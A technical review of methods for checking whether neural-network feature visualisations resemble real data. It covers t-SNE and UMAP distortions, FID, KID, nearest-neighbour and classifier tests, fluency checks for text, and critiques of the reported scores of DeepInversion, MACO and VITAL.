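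The best-known use of these maps in feature visualisation is the activation atlas. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) describes how to make one:

1. Run a million randomly chosen ImageNet training images through Inception-V1 and record the activation vector at one random position in each, avoiding the edges.
2. Use UMAP to arrange the million vectors on a flat map.
3. Lay a grid over the map and average the vectors in each cell.
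4. Generate a feature visualisation for each average and draw it in its cell.

In a middle layer, the atlas has a region of animal heads, followed by fur, then legs and feet, then bare ground. For atlases of a single class, t-SNE generally gave better results, perhaps because there were fewer vectors.

An activation atlas organises what a network represents, but it does not test whether its pictures resemble real data. Each picture's position depends on the activations of the photographs in its cell, not on the activations the picture itself produces. To test the resemblance, a researcher would have to run the picture through the network and compare its activations with those in the cell. The average activations in a cell, which the picture is optimised to match, could also be a misleading target, because there may be no real image patch with activations close to them.

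An atlas built from photographs also leaves out activations that occur only in visualisations. According to the article, a smooth path across the atlas, such as one from water to beach to cliffs, may not be smooth in the layer's full space.

Bergam and colleagues prove more general limits for t-SNE. Adding the same constant to every squared distance between points doesn't change its output. Suppose the squared distance is 1 between photographs of the same breed of dog and 9 between photographs of different breeds. The distances are 1 and 3, so the breeds are well separated. Adding 1,000 gives squared distances of 1,001 and 1,009, and the distances then differ by only 0.4%. t-SNE can draw the same map for both sets of distances, so a wide gap on the map does not show that the gap is wide in the network.

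Extreme outliers are a more serious problem for visualisations. Bergam and colleagues prove that once t-SNE has settled on a map of many points, no single point can sit much further from the rest than three times their width, however far away it really is. In practice, the separation was usually far smaller. In a sample of 5,050 financial transactions, t-SNE mixed the 50 fraudulent ones with the others, whereas PCA kept most of them apart. They fitted PCA with the outliers included, which may have helped, since outliers can pull the axes towards themselves. Either way, a t-SNE map could place a visualisation inside a cluster of photographs when it actually lies far outside.

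Points in the middle can be just as disruptive. Bergam and colleagues generated 400 points in two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed the clusters clearly. When they added one point at the overall mean, the clusters disappeared from the map. In so many dimensions, the mean is closer to most points than those points are to each other, so it became the nearest neighbour of most of them. A visualisation with average-like activations might distort a map in the same way. This is hard to avoid with standard t-SNE because it doesn't learn a transformation that can be applied to new points, so the visualisations have to be included in the fit.

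UMAP can add new points to an existing map, which avoids that difficulty. In a short comparison, Bergam and colleagues found that UMAP reacted less to a single central point, but several such points could still change its clusters considerably. UMAP was also highly unstable when all the points were nearly the same distance apart.

### What the VITAL plot can support

The VITAL paper plots photographs and visualisations together using t-SNE, not PCA. Görgün and colleagues took activations from the second-to-last layer of ResNet50 for training photographs of five dog breeds, and mapped them with visualisations from four methods. The photographs formed five separate clusters. The Fourier method's visualisations all fell on a single point away from the photographs, while VITAL's appeared at the centres of the correct clusters.

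In the supplement, Görgün and colleagues repeated the comparison between VITAL and MACO on four other networks, including two vision transformers, and reported a similar pattern. They also divided the training photographs of three classes into ten clusters each and made a VITAL image from the 50 photographs nearest to each cluster's centre. On the maps, these images were spread across each class instead of gathering in one place.

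The maps provide reasonable evidence that VITAL's images have photographs of the right breed as neighbours. This agrees with ResNet50's classifications, which were correct for 99.9% of the images VITAL generated for it. The maps also suggest that the Fourier images have more in common with each other than with the photographs. They cannot show how far the Fourier images are from the photographs, because t-SNE distorts that distance.

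The central position of VITAL's images is harder to interpret. The middle of a cluster on a t-SNE map may not be the class mean in the network. Even if it were, an image there would be atypical, because most real images lie further from the mean. VITAL also optimises its images to match the activations of real photographs, so some closeness is expected.

A more informative analysis would fit PCA to the training photographs' deviations from their breed means, then project held-out photographs and all four sets of visualisations onto the same components. Reporting the residual norm and both parts of d² for every image would show whether VITAL's images are typical of their breeds, unusually close to the breed average, or abnormal in directions that a two-dimensional plot can't show.

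## Scoring sets of visualisations and using nearest neighbours or classifiers

The tests so far mostly score one visualisation at a time, but a researcher comparing two visualisation methods may have hundreds of images from each. Scoring every image separately can miss a fault in the set as a whole. If a method produced 500 copies of one typical photograph, each copy would pass, even though the set had none of the variety of real images. A good score for a set doesn't guarantee that any particular image in it is normal.

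### Fréchet Inception distance

To compute the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), a program runs the real images and the visualisations through the same network. It records each image's activations in a late layer, then calculates the mean vector and covariance matrix of each set. With r for real images and v for visualisations,

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_v‖² + tr(Σ_r + Σ_v − 2(Σ_r Σ_v)^½)

where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix and the power of ½ is a matrix square root. For a single channel, this simplifies to

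FID = (μ_r − μ_v)² + (σ_r − σ_v)²

If the photographs have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3, and the visualisations have a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 1, the FID is 9 + 4 = 13.

The FID is the squared Wasserstein distance between two Gaussians with these means and covariances, so it ignores any other difference between the two sets. Suppose half the photographs give 3 in some channel and the other half give 7. Half the visualisations give 5, a quarter give about 2.2 and a quarter give about 7.8. Both sets have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, so the FID is zero, although no photograph gives 5.

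The FID is unsuitable for judging a single visualisation because one image has no spread. If we set its covariance matrix to zero, the formula becomes

‖μ_r − x‖² + tr(Σ_r)

The second term is the same for every image, so differences in this score depend only on ordinary distance from the mean. In the toy layer with channels for fur and eyes, photograph 5 at (8, 8) and the visualisation at (8, 2) both score 18 + 10 = 28. An image exactly at the mean gets the best possible score, 10.

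Small sets have a similar problem. Suppose a layer has 2,048 independent Gaussian channels with a variance of 1, and we know the real mean and covariance matrix exactly. If the visualisations come from the same distribution, the true FID is zero, but the average estimate depends on how many there are:

| Images in the set | Average FID |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 |
| 500 | about 2,140 |
| 10,000 | about 108 |
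| 50,000 | about 21 |

With 500 images, the estimated covariance matrix has no variance in at least 1,549 directions, and each of these adds to the FID as if it were a real difference. Activations in real networks vary mostly in far fewer directions, which reduces the bias. Comparing sets of equal size is fairer but doesn't fully remove the bias, which also depends on how much each set varies.

The FID also depends on which network supplies the activations. Multiplying every activation by 10 multiplies the FID by 100, so values from two networks are not on a common scale. Changing the network can also change the ranking of methods, as it did for VITAL and DeepInversion. Inception-v3 is the usual choice, whichever network the visualisations are meant to explain.

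### What the kernel-based alternative improves

Kernel Inception distance (KID) compares the images in pairs instead of fitting Gaussians. Its usual measure of similarity between two activation vectors, called a kernel, is

k(x, y) = (xᵀy/p + 1)³

where p is the number of channels. The distance is then

KID = average k(v, v′) + average k(r, r′) − 2 × average k(v, r)

The first average covers all pairs of different visualisations, the second all pairs of different real images, and the third all pairs with one of each. If the two sets come from the same distribution, pairs within a set are on average as similar as pairs across sets, so the terms cancel.

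Pairs that match an image with itself would inflate the first two averages, especially in small sets, because they make up a fifth of all pairs in a set of 5 images but only 1 in 500 in a set of 500. Leaving them out removes this bias, so the average KID over many samples is correct for sets of two or more images. A single estimate can still be far off, and may be negative.

The cubic kernel also makes the KID sensitive to differences in skewness, which don't affect the FID. But the KID wouldn't detect the difference in the example with values of 3 and 7, because both sets are symmetric. The KID still depends on the choice of network, and it can't score a single visualisation because it needs pairs.

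Either score needs a baseline from real images. For 500 visualisations of 500 classes, the researcher can draw many sets of 500 held-out photographs with the same mix of classes, score each set against the same reference set, and rank the visualisations' score among the results. The classes need to match because a set of photographs from only a few classes would also get a poor score.

### Distance to the nearest real activations

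A nearest-neighbour score works for a single input and does not assume that the activations are Gaussian. The program measures the distance from the visualisation's activation vector to every vector in the reference set, sorts the distances and takes the k-th smallest:

d_k(x) = ‖a(x) − a(r₍ₖ₎)‖

Here a(x) is the activation vector of x, and r₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest reference image to x. Unlike a distance from the mean, this score would detect a visualisation halfway between the burritos and dogs in the earlier example.

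Nearest-neighbour distances can mislead when the reference set is sparse, because it leaves large gaps between real images. In the toy layer, the visualisation at (8, 2) is 2.8 units from its nearest photograph, at (6, 4). Photograph 5, at (8, 8), is 4.2 units from its nearest neighbour, so the visualisation looks more normal than a real photograph. With thousands of photographs from the same distribution, photograph 5 would have much closer neighbours, but hardly any photographs would be near (8, 2).

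In a layer with many channels, adding reference images reduces the distance to the nearest neighbour slowly. If activations vary in m directions around a typical image, halving that distance takes about 2ᵐ times as many images, which is about a million times as many for m = 20. The score is therefore hard to interpret without the size of the reference set, and the held-out photographs need to be scored against the same set.

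Density also varies between classes. A distance of 10 would be unusually large in a class whose photographs are typically 4 units from their nearest neighbours, but not in one where that distance is typically 12. One solution is to rank the visualisation only among held-out photographs of its own class. Another is to divide its distance by the typical nearest-neighbour distance of the reference images around it.

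With k = 1, one mislabelled photograph can make a strange visualisation look normal. A larger k reduces that risk, but it could make a visualisation of a rare pose look abnormal, for example if k = 10 and the reference set has only eight photographs of that pose. Unusually small distances are also suspicious, as with Mahalanobis distance.

### How MACO scored

Fel and colleagues evaluated MACO, their method of fixing an image's frequency magnitudes, using a nearest-neighbour score, the FID and a test on other networks. They compared it with the Fourier method of Olah and colleagues and with CBR, which optimises pixels directly. They made 500 visualisations of ImageNet class outputs for each of the vision transformers FlexiViT and ViT and the convolutional network ResNetV2.

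What they call the plausibility score is the distance to the single nearest real image of the class, measured in the network's intermediate layers. For the FID, they used Inception-v3 and ImageNet validation images, and cropped the visualisations from 512 to 299 pixels around the centre. Lower is better for both scores:

| Score | Method | FlexiViT | ViT | ResNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | MACO | 1,473 | 1,097 | 1,248 |
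| Plausibility | Fourier | 1,815 | 1,817 | 1,837 |
| Plausibility | CBR | 1,866 | 1,920 | 1,933 |
| FID | MACO | 230.68 | 241.68 | 312.66 |
| FID | Fourier | 250.25 | 257.81 | 318.15 |
| FID | CBR | 247.12 | 268.59 | 346.41 |

MACO was best in every column. Its plausibility distance was 19% to 40% shorter than the Fourier method's, but its FID was only 2% to 8% lower. On FlexiViT, the order of the other methods also depends on which score is used.

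The table has no scores for held-out photographs, so we can't tell whether a plausibility distance of 1,473 is close to normal. The FIDs are hard to interpret for the same reason, and with only 500 images, part of each value is probably due to the small sample. If each visualisation was of a different class, the FID also has to pool the classes, so swapping the "cat" and "dog" visualisations would leave it unchanged.

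A separate experiment on FlexiViT removed parts of MACO one at a time. The full method had a plausibility distance of 572 and an FID of 211, far enough from the 1,473 and 231 in the main comparison that the settings were presumably different. Removing the transparency mask slightly improved the FID but raised the plausibility distance by 46, nearly half of MACO's lead of 102 over the Fourier method in that experiment. Fel and colleagues conclude that the mask doesn't significantly affect any score, but comparing the methods without it would be safer.

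The third score, transferability, is the share of visualisations that other classifiers assign to the intended class. Each cell gives the percentage for MACO, then for the Fourier method:

| Classifier | Made for FlexiViT | Made for ViT | Made for ResNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 68 / 38 | 48 / 37 | 93 / 36 |
| VGG16 | 64 / 30 | 50 / 30 | 90 / 20 |
| Xception | 85 / 61 | 73 / 62 | 97 / 64 |
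| EfficientNet | 88 / 25 | 63 / 25 | 82 / 21 |
| ConvNeXt | 96 / 52 | 84 / 55 | 93 / 60 |
| DenseNet | 84 / 32 | 66 / 31 | 93 / 25 |

MACO did better in all 18 comparisons. This is good evidence that its images depend less on the quirks of one network, but not direct evidence that they resemble the training data. VGG16 correctly classifies only about 71% of ImageNet's validation photographs, so its 90% on MACO's ResNetV2 images means that they are unusually clear examples of their classes, not that they are more realistic than photographs. The ResNetV2 images also had the highest average transferability of MACO's three sets but the worst FID.

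A low score doesn't necessarily count against a visualisation either. If a network recognises a class by an odd texture that other networks don't use, an accurate visualisation of that class will transfer badly to them. The test has no obvious equivalent for inner units, because other networks have no matching label.

Fel and colleagues warn that no single score is sufficient and that the three together give a more complete evaluation. They left methods that use a generative model trained on real images out of the comparison, because such methods would inevitably do better on plausibility and FID. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a thesis that presents MACO again, repeats the claim that MACO's results are better both visually and numerically.

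An experiment in which 174 people did the task for class outputs, using partly covered photographs, offers some independent support. They chose correctly more often with MACO's images than with the Fourier images, which were not significantly better than no visualisations. Fel and colleagues still caution that their scores measure closeness to real images, and that an image close to real ones isn't necessarily informative.

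These scores depend so much on their settings that a report should give k, the layer, the size of each set and the scoring network. Becker, Oppelt and colleagues (2026) similarly urge researchers in *Metric Hub*, a guide to 60 measures of medical data quality, to record why they chose a measure, along with its parameters and any thresholds.

### Training a classifier to tell real from generated

Instead of choosing a distance, a researcher can train a classifier to separate real images from visualisations and measure its accuracy on new examples. If the two sets come from the same distribution, no classifier can do better than chance on average. With equal numbers of each, the best possible accuracy is

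(1 + TV) / 2

where TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap at all. Any classifier's true accuracy therefore gives a lower limit on the difference between the sets.

Geirhos and colleagues trained such a classifier as part of the circuit that made visualisations misleading. They optimised images for each of Inception-V1's 1,000 class outputs in 35 runs and saved 15 steps from every run, which gave 525,000 synthetic images. They trained the classifier on 472,500 of these and 1,281,167 ImageNet photographs, and used the remaining synthetic images for testing. The classifier worked directly on pixels and had only six convolutional layers with 16 channels each, followed by one output.

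The classifier was 99.49% accurate on held-out images, with 99.66% accuracy on photographs and 99.31% on synthetic images. Reporting the two rates separately is useful because a classifier that labelled everything "real" would have been 73% accurate on the training mix. Together, the rates imply a total variation distance of at least about 0.99 between the distributions of photographs and synthetic images.

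The training and test visualisations came from different class outputs, so the classifier could not succeed by memorising what each output's images looked like. It was also 99.19% accurate on visualisations of another network, a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial images. It seldom misclassified photographs from other datasets. Adding the whole circuit to Inception-V1 left 98.62% of the network's predictions unchanged on NINCO.

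Geirhos and colleagues saved images from intermediate steps because the circuit had to recognise a visualisation throughout the optimisation. They describe the task as relatively simple, since the images start as random noise and always remain clearly different from photographs. The saved steps were spaced logarithmically, so more of them came from the early, noisier part of the optimisation, and the 99.31% also covers these unfinished visualisations. But if each run contributed one finished image, the classifier must have detected at least about 90% of the finished images, even if it made all its mistakes on them.

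A classifier can reach high accuracy using trivial cues. ImageNet photographs are JPEG files, for example, so it might learn to detect traces of compression. Other possible cues are oversaturated colours, resizing and fine repeated patterns. Saving the photographs and visualisations in the same format removes some of these. One way to check for trivial cues is to train a very simple classifier on only average colour and the frequency spectrum. If it does almost as well, the original result is weak evidence about whether the visualisations contain realistic objects.

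A classifier that uses pixels also can't show whether the difference matters inside the network. To test this, the researcher can train a separate classifier on the activations at each layer. Real and generated images might be easy to separate in the early layers but much harder later on, which would suggest that they differ mainly in texture. Training the same classifier to distinguish between photographs from two datasets would provide a baseline.

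Accuracy near 50% is equally ambiguous. The classifier may be too small, may have had too few examples, or may have received activations averaged over positions when the visualisations differ from photographs only in where the activations occur. The test set may also be too small. With 200 test images, an observed accuracy of 50% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so the true accuracy could be 57%. One check is to blur some photographs slightly or raise one channel's activation, then see whether the same kind of classifier can learn to detect the change. If it can't, its failure to separate the visualisations from photographs is not evidence that they are realistic.

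### Checks for text

Text needs different checks because language models read tokens (words or pieces of words) and convert each one into a vector called an embedding. Optimisation can change an embedding freely, so the result may not correspond to any token. The natural check is to measure the cosine similarity between the optimised vector and the closest embedding of a real token.

Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, optimised one-token inputs for 924 neurons in the language model BERT. The inputs' average similarity to their closest word was only 0.124, whereas "sofa" has a similarity of 0.67 to "couch" and 0.15 to "unit". The optimised inputs activated their neurons at 42.5 on average, compared with 1.28 for the most activating real word, and in a PCA plot they lay in a separate region from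 the vocabulary. For 99.7% of the inputs, the closest word was not the one that activated the neuron most, so it would be misleading to treat the closest word as the neuron's meaning.

*Language Model Features*, a page on a personal website, objects that cosine similarity shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. This is true of unrelated vectors, so a low value needs a baseline. If the embeddings of BERT's 30,522 vocabulary entries pointed in random directions in 768 dimensions, a random vector would have a similarity of about 0.15 to the closest one. The optimised inputs therefore seem no closer to real words than random vectors would be. The best baseline would be each real word's similarity to its closest neighbour.

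Restricting the search to real tokens solves this problem, but it can produce phrases that nobody would write. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, found an average similarity of 0.24 when they optimised embeddings freely in an earlier model. When they pushed the optimisation towards real words, one result was "fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas", which activated a food-related neuron more strongly than any phrase they found in their collection of captions.

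The likelihood of the whole text can reveal this. A language model estimates the probability of each token given those before it, and the average cross-entropy is

H = −(1/n) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

where pᵢ is the probability of token i. Higher values mean less likely text. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, measured this for passages of 12 tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text, using the model Pythia-12B. The mean was 3.7 and the standard deviation 1.1, so they treated prompts below 6, about two standard deviations above the mean, as within the normal range.

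They optimised prompts for one neuron that responds to phrases such as "for example". A prompt with a cross-entropy of 3.48 gave an activation of 7.34. The strongest prompt they list gave 10.16, but its cross-entropy was 8.16, about four standard deviations above the mean. They also optimised prompts for random directions in the model's activations. Without a limit on cross-entropy, these prompts gave stronger responses than the best passages from 100 million tokens of real text. When they limited cross-entropy to below 6, the real passages gave slightly stronger responses, so much of the advantage of optimisation came from unlikely text.

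A prompt can have a normal average cross-entropy even if one of its tokens is bizarre. If 11 tokens each contribute 3 and the twelfth contributes 15, the average is 4, which is close to that of ordinary text. The researcher should also look at the highest value. Very low cross-entropy can be suspicious too, because repeated phrases are easy to predict. The baseline passages need to be the same length as the prompt, since the first few tokens of any text are harder to predict.

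Some methods build this check into the search. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) lets the user set a cross-entropy threshold and penalises only prompts above it. Such a prompt may have a normal likelihood only because the optimisation required it.

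## When the visualisation was optimised to pass the test

A good score is evidence of resemblance only if an unrealistic image would probably have scored worse. Suppose 90% of realistic visualisations pass some test but only 10% of unrealistic ones do. A pass then multiplies the odds that a visualisation is realistic by 9. If a researcher adds the test score to the objective, the optimisation may push nearly every image past the cut-off, so that 99% of realistic images and 95% of unrealistic ones pass. A pass then multiplies the odds by only 1.04, though a failure still divides them by 5.

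Choosing settings by their test scores has a similar but usually weaker effect. Published methods provide examples of both problems.

### DeepInversion and stored layer statistics

Many convolutional networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale each channel using its mean and variance. During training, these layers keep running averages of both figures, so the finished network contains a summary of how the training images activated it. Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019), in *Dreaming to Distill*, used this summary to generate images without access to the training data. Their method, DeepInversion, minimises

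classification loss + pixel penalties + α × Σ (‖m_l − M_l‖ + ‖v_l − V_l‖)

Here m_l and v_l are the channel means and variances at layer l over a batch of generated images, M_l and V_l are the stored values, and α weights the matching term. The sum runs over the layers.

If the optimisation works, these images will have normal channel means and variances, so a test of those statistics adds little. The images can still combine channels abnormally. In the toy layer with channels for fur and eyes, the five photographs have a mean of 5 and a variance of 5 in each channel. A batch of visualisations at (2, 8), (4, 4), (5, 5), (6, 6) and (8, 2) has the same means and variances, so its matching term is zero. But the covariance between its channels is −4, while the photographs' is 4. Its average squared Mahalanobis distance from the photographs' mean is 7.3, and the photographs' own average is 1.6.

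The matching term applies to the whole batch, so one image can be unusual if others compensate. The stored values are also computed across all classes. To match them, a goldfish image generated on its own might need as much activation in a wheel channel as the average training image has. This may be why batch size matters so much. When Görgün and colleagues made DeepInversion images for ResNet50, the FID (lower is better) was 35.8 with batches of 64 and 123.8 with one image at a time.

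Yin and colleagues checked whether their images depended on quirks of the network that generated them, a ResNet-50, by giving them to four other ImageNet classifiers. These are the percentages that each assigned to the intended class, with and without the matching term:

| Classifier | With matching (DeepInversion) | Without matching |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 80.1 | 6.7 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 90.9 | 13.9 |
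| Inception-V3 | 92.7 | 27.6 |
| ResNet-18 | 94.4 | 28.0 |

Görgün and colleagues got a much less favourable result with CLIP, which learned from images and their captions instead of ImageNet's labels. CLIP identified the class of only 29.9% of their DeepInversion images for ResNet50, compared with 69.1% of real photographs. The ImageNet classifiers may all rely on cues that CLIP does not use, but the two groups also used different settings, including batches of 1,216 images in the original study and 64 in the later one. Testing all the networks on the same images would show which explanation is right.

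Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their images tend to have similar colours and backgrounds, such as plain green for grass. Matching the layer statistics did not prevent this.

### VITAL's objective

VITAL, the method of Görgün and colleagues, doesn't maximise the class logit at all. It matches each channel's sorted activations to a profile averaged over real images. The loss is

L = Σ over layers of the average (zᵢ − rᵢ)² + pixel penalties

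where zᵢ is an activation of the generated image and rᵢ is the profile value with the same rank in that channel. In the earlier example of a photograph with activations of 2, 2, 6 and 2 and a visualisation with 4, 0, 4 and 4, the optimisation would have to raise the 0 to 2 and one of the 4s to 6, and lower the other two 4s to 2. The loss does not specify where in the image the strongest activation should be.

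For a class output, the reference images are 50 random training images of the class. For an inner unit, they are the 50 patches that activate it most, and VITAL multiplies every activation by its relevance to the unit before matching.

This objective nearly guarantees that some of VITAL's scores will be good. ResNet50 averages each channel of its last block over all positions and computes the logits as weighted sums of these averages. If VITAL matches the sorted activations in that block perfectly, each channel average equals its mean over the 50 photographs, and so does each logit. The intended class will then almost always have the highest logit. The FID based on ResNet50 uses the same channel averages, so VITAL's objective directly improves that score too.

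### VITAL's scores

Görgün and colleagues made visualisations for five networks. They report FIDs computed from the activations of the network under study and FIDs computed from ResNet50's. The main table gives the first kind, although they write that its FIDs come from ResNet50.

| Network | Method | Classified correctly by the same network | FID, same network | FID, ResNet50 | Identified by CLIP |
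|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | MACO | 29.4% | 360.7 | 360.7 | 12.9% |
| ResNet50 | DeepInversion | 100% | 35.8 | 35.8 | 29.9% |
| ResNet50 | VITAL | 99.9% | 58.8 | 58.8 | 66.6% |
| ConvNeXt | MACO | 66.1% | 62.6 | 369.6 | 7.2% |
| ConvNeXt | VITAL | 99.97% | 3.9 | 88.6 | 63.5% |
| DenseNet121 | MACO | 9.2% | 1.80 | 418.6 | 9.3% |
| DenseNet121 | DeepInversion | 100% | 0.20 | 93.3 | 10.0% |
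| DenseNet121 | VITAL | 99.9% | 0.27 | 79.4 | 58.7% |
| ViT-L-16 | MACO | 44.3% | 947.0 | 371.5 | 3.9% |
| ViT-L-16 | VITAL | 99.8% | 126.3 | 128.0 | 68.2% |
| ViT-L-32 | MACO | 24.9% | 2,318.9 | 280.8 | 17.5% |
| ViT-L-32 | VITAL | 89.6% | 147.3 | 174.3 | 56.0% |

The first two scores use the same network as VITAL's objective and a closely related statistic. The second FID uses ResNet50's activations, so for every other network it scores the images in a different network from the one used to optimise them, and VITAL's advantage shrinks each time. For ViT-L-32, MACO's FID is 16 times VITAL's with ViT-L-32's own activations but 1.6 times with ResNet50's. These ratios are only roughly comparable because FIDs from different networks are not on a common scale, but the pattern is what we would expect if part of VITAL's advantage came from scoring the images in the network used to optimise them.

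CLIP shares neither a network nor a statistic with the objective, so its results are the strongest automated evidence for VITAL. It identified 56% to 68% of VITAL's images, at most 30% of those from MACO or DeepInversion, and 65% to 71% of photographs that the network under study had classified correctly. But CLIP measures how clearly an image shows its class, not how closely it resembles the training data. For ViT-L-16, it identified more of VITAL's images (68.2%) than of the photographs (64.8%).

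The FID and CLIP also favour different settings. Görgün and colleagues varied the number of reference images for ResNet50:

| Reference images | FID | Identified by CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40.3 | 57.6% |
| 10 | 48.9 | 62.4% |
| 20 | 54.5 | 62.9% |
| 50 | 58.8 | 66.6% |
| 100 | 59.3 | 65.7% |

An image that matches the average of 5 photographs probably keeps more of their individual details than one that matches the average of 50. A set of such images would vary more, as photographs do, which would lower the FID. CLIP's results are not fully independent either if they influenced the choice of 50. However, the 9-point difference between using 5 and 50 images is far too small to explain VITAL's 37-point lead over DeepInversion.

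The VITAL study may also have used settings that didn't suit MACO, which would make the comparison unfair. MACO maximises the class logit, yet ResNet50 assigned only 29.4% of MACO's images to the intended class. In Fel and colleagues' own tests, even classifiers that played no part in the optimisation assigned at least 48% of MACO's images to the right class, although those tests used other networks, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

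The results for inner units raise the same doubt. Görgün and colleagues compared visualisations of 90 units with the 50 photographs that activated each unit most strongly. When one visualisation and one photograph were paired at random, the visualisation activated the unit more strongly 56% of the time for VITAL, 31% for the Fourier method and 26% for MACO. Görgün and colleagues treat a higher figure as better, but for a test of resemblance the ideal is about 50%, and VITAL is closest. However, Borowski and colleagues had found that Fourier visualisations activated units of Inception-V1 about ten times as strongly as the top photographs did, so the low figures here may be due to weak optimisation.

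### What people made of VITAL's images

People can judge visualisations without using the network or the statistic in the objective. Görgün and colleagues gave 58 participants three tasks. In two of them, participants rated from 1 to 5 how well class visualisations matched the class name, and how well visualisations of inner units matched patches that strongly activated those units. In the third, they described class visualisations in their own words, and a language model measured how close each description was to the class name.

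VITAL did best in all three tasks. In the description task, its median similarity was more than 0.2 higher than DeepInversion's or MACO's. At the 5th percentile, VITAL scored about 0.5 and the others about 0.25. The patch task is a less independent test than the other two, because VITAL had optimised its images to match such patches. The description task is the most convincing, since participants saw neither a class name nor any photographs.

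In a second study, 42 people used visualisations to predict how covering part of an image would affect a unit of ResNet50. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Method | Class outputs | Inner units |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 100 | 95.2 |
| DeepInversion | 100 | not applicable |
| MACO | 92.9 | 88.9 |
| Fourier | 90.5 | 87.3 |

The study covered only four class outputs and nine inner units. The percentages for class outputs are consistent with 42 answers per method, which would put VITAL just three answers ahead of MACO.

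### Choosing settings by similarity

Tagade and Rumbelow used path similarity to choose the random transformations for their prototypes, though they did not include it in the loss. They tried all 125 combinations of five options each for rescaling, rotation and shifting. For each combination, they generated a goldfish image for ResNet-18, measured the Spearman correlation between its activations and the mean activations of 100 goldfish photographs at each layer, and averaged the correlations over all layers. The best combination scored 0.564 and the fifth best scored 0.560. The best one rescaled the image by a factor of 0.7 to 1.3, rotated it by up to 180 degrees and shifted it by up to half its size.

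Choosing the highest of many scores favours those that are high by chance. If all 125 combinations were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best score would still be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. Testing the chosen combination on new classes removes this bias. Tagade and Rumbelow did this, as goldfish, the class used to choose the combination, is not among the 11 classes in their results. The average for those classes in ResNet-18 was 0.54, not far below the goldfish score. They also tested Inception-V1, which they had not used to choose the combination.

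Testing on new classes doesn't help if the measure favours something other than resemblance. An average-like image can have a higher path similarity than any photograph, so choosing transformations by path similarity will tend to favour those that produce average-like images of every class. The prototypes' high path similarity is therefore partly a result of the tuning. Their low L1 distances are somewhat better evidence because L1 distance was not used to choose the transformations, but they are calculated from the same activations and class means.

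### Generative models as priors

Some methods use a generative model to keep the image realistic. A generator G, trained on real images, turns a list of numbers h into an image G(h). The optimisation changes h instead of the pixels to maximise a(G(h)), the target unit's activation on that image. Since G produces realistic images for most ordinary values of h, the result will probably pass many tests of resemblance whichever unit the researcher chooses.

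The difficulty is telling from the image what the unit responds to. If a unit responds only to stripes, the visualisation may still show a whole tiger in a jungle, because G has learned that stripes often occur on tigers and tigers in jungles. Görgün and colleagues consider this uncertainty a key drawback of generative priors. They see diffusion models as a promising way to make visualisations photorealistic, but warn that the generator could add artefacts that make the image less faithful to the network.

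One check is to edit out a detail, such as a jungle, and measure the unit's activation again. If the activation stays the same, the detail probably came from the generator. Another check is to repeat the optimisation with a generator trained on different data, although both generators may have learned the same associations. Random outputs of the original generator are also a useful baseline, because they show how realistic an image would look if the target unit had no influence on it.

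### Tests outside the objective

The easiest remedy is to leave some layers out of the objective and test the images on those. Görgün and colleagues found that matching only the first and last blocks of ResNet50 was enough to produce high-quality images, so a researcher could reserve the middle blocks for testing. This reduces control over the image, and other networks may need more layers in the objective. The test is also only partly independent, because the middle blocks compute their activations from the first block's output and supply the input to the last.

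Fresh reference images can reveal whether a visualisation copies peculiarities of the photographs it was matched to. When Görgün and colleagues took VITAL's reference images from ImageNet's test set instead of its training set, the FID rose from 58.8 to 65.9 and CLIP's accuracy fell from 66.6% to 61.6%. If they compared both sets of visualisations with the same training photographs, the modest rise in FID suggests that VITAL depends little on the exact photographs it uses. However, this approach leaves fewer images for the optimisation. It also can't make a statistic independent, because new photographs of a class have similar channel statistics to the old ones.

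Testing a visualisation on a second network can reveal that it exploits quirks of the first. But an accurate visualisation may also fail this test if it shows a cue that only the first network uses.

A different kind of statistic avoids this problem because it can use the same network. The covariance between channels is a natural choice for DeepInversion, while the choice for VITAL would be a measure that includes positions, such as path similarity computed without averaging. Görgün and colleagues say that VITAL's images sometimes lack spatial coherence, particularly for non-rigid objects, so a measure of position might well reveal faults. One drawback is that a failure may concern a property irrelevant to the researcher's claim. The new statistic also stops being independent once someone uses it to improve the method.

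### Predictions about new photographs

The most useful independent test is to predict from the visualisation how the network will treat new photographs, as Tagade and Rumbelow did when they expected ResNet-18 to do worse on gowns worn by darker-skinned people and on mortarboards shown with a face. Besides accuracy, they measured the probability that the network gave to "academic gown":

| Photographs | Accuracy | Average probability of "academic gown" |
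|---|---|---|
| Gowns, lighter-skinned people | 72.5% | 0.62 |
| Gowns, darker-skinned people | 60% | 0.54 |
| Mortarboards without a face | 92.3% | 0.05 |
| Mortarboards with a face | 70.5% | 0.25 |

Both predictions came true, but the evidence is much stronger for mortarboards. The gap for gowns is only about 1.3 standard errors with the reported 50 photographs per group, and that sample size is doubtful because 72.5% of 50 is not a whole number. Tagade and Rumbelow don't give the number of mortarboard photographs, but the gap of 21.8 percentage points would be about 2.9 standard errors with 50 per group and 2.1 with 25.

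They also collected the gown photographs from the internet after making the prediction. They tried to match the two groups for quality, setting and size, but it would be safer to have someone who doesn't know the prediction choose the photographs.

It is also unclear how much the prototypes contributed. ImageNet's gown photographs over-represent lighter-skinned people, so someone could have made the same prediction by looking at the training data. A better experiment would give one group the visualisations and another group the training photographs or just the class names, then count how many of each group's predictions came true. This takes more time than computing a distance and requires many predictions.

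### What a pass can hide

A visualisation that passes an independent test may still miss some of what a unit responds to. A network's normal accuracy on photographs also does not show that its visualisations are trustworthy, because Geirhos and colleagues altered all the last-layer visualisations of Inception-V1 with almost no loss of accuracy.

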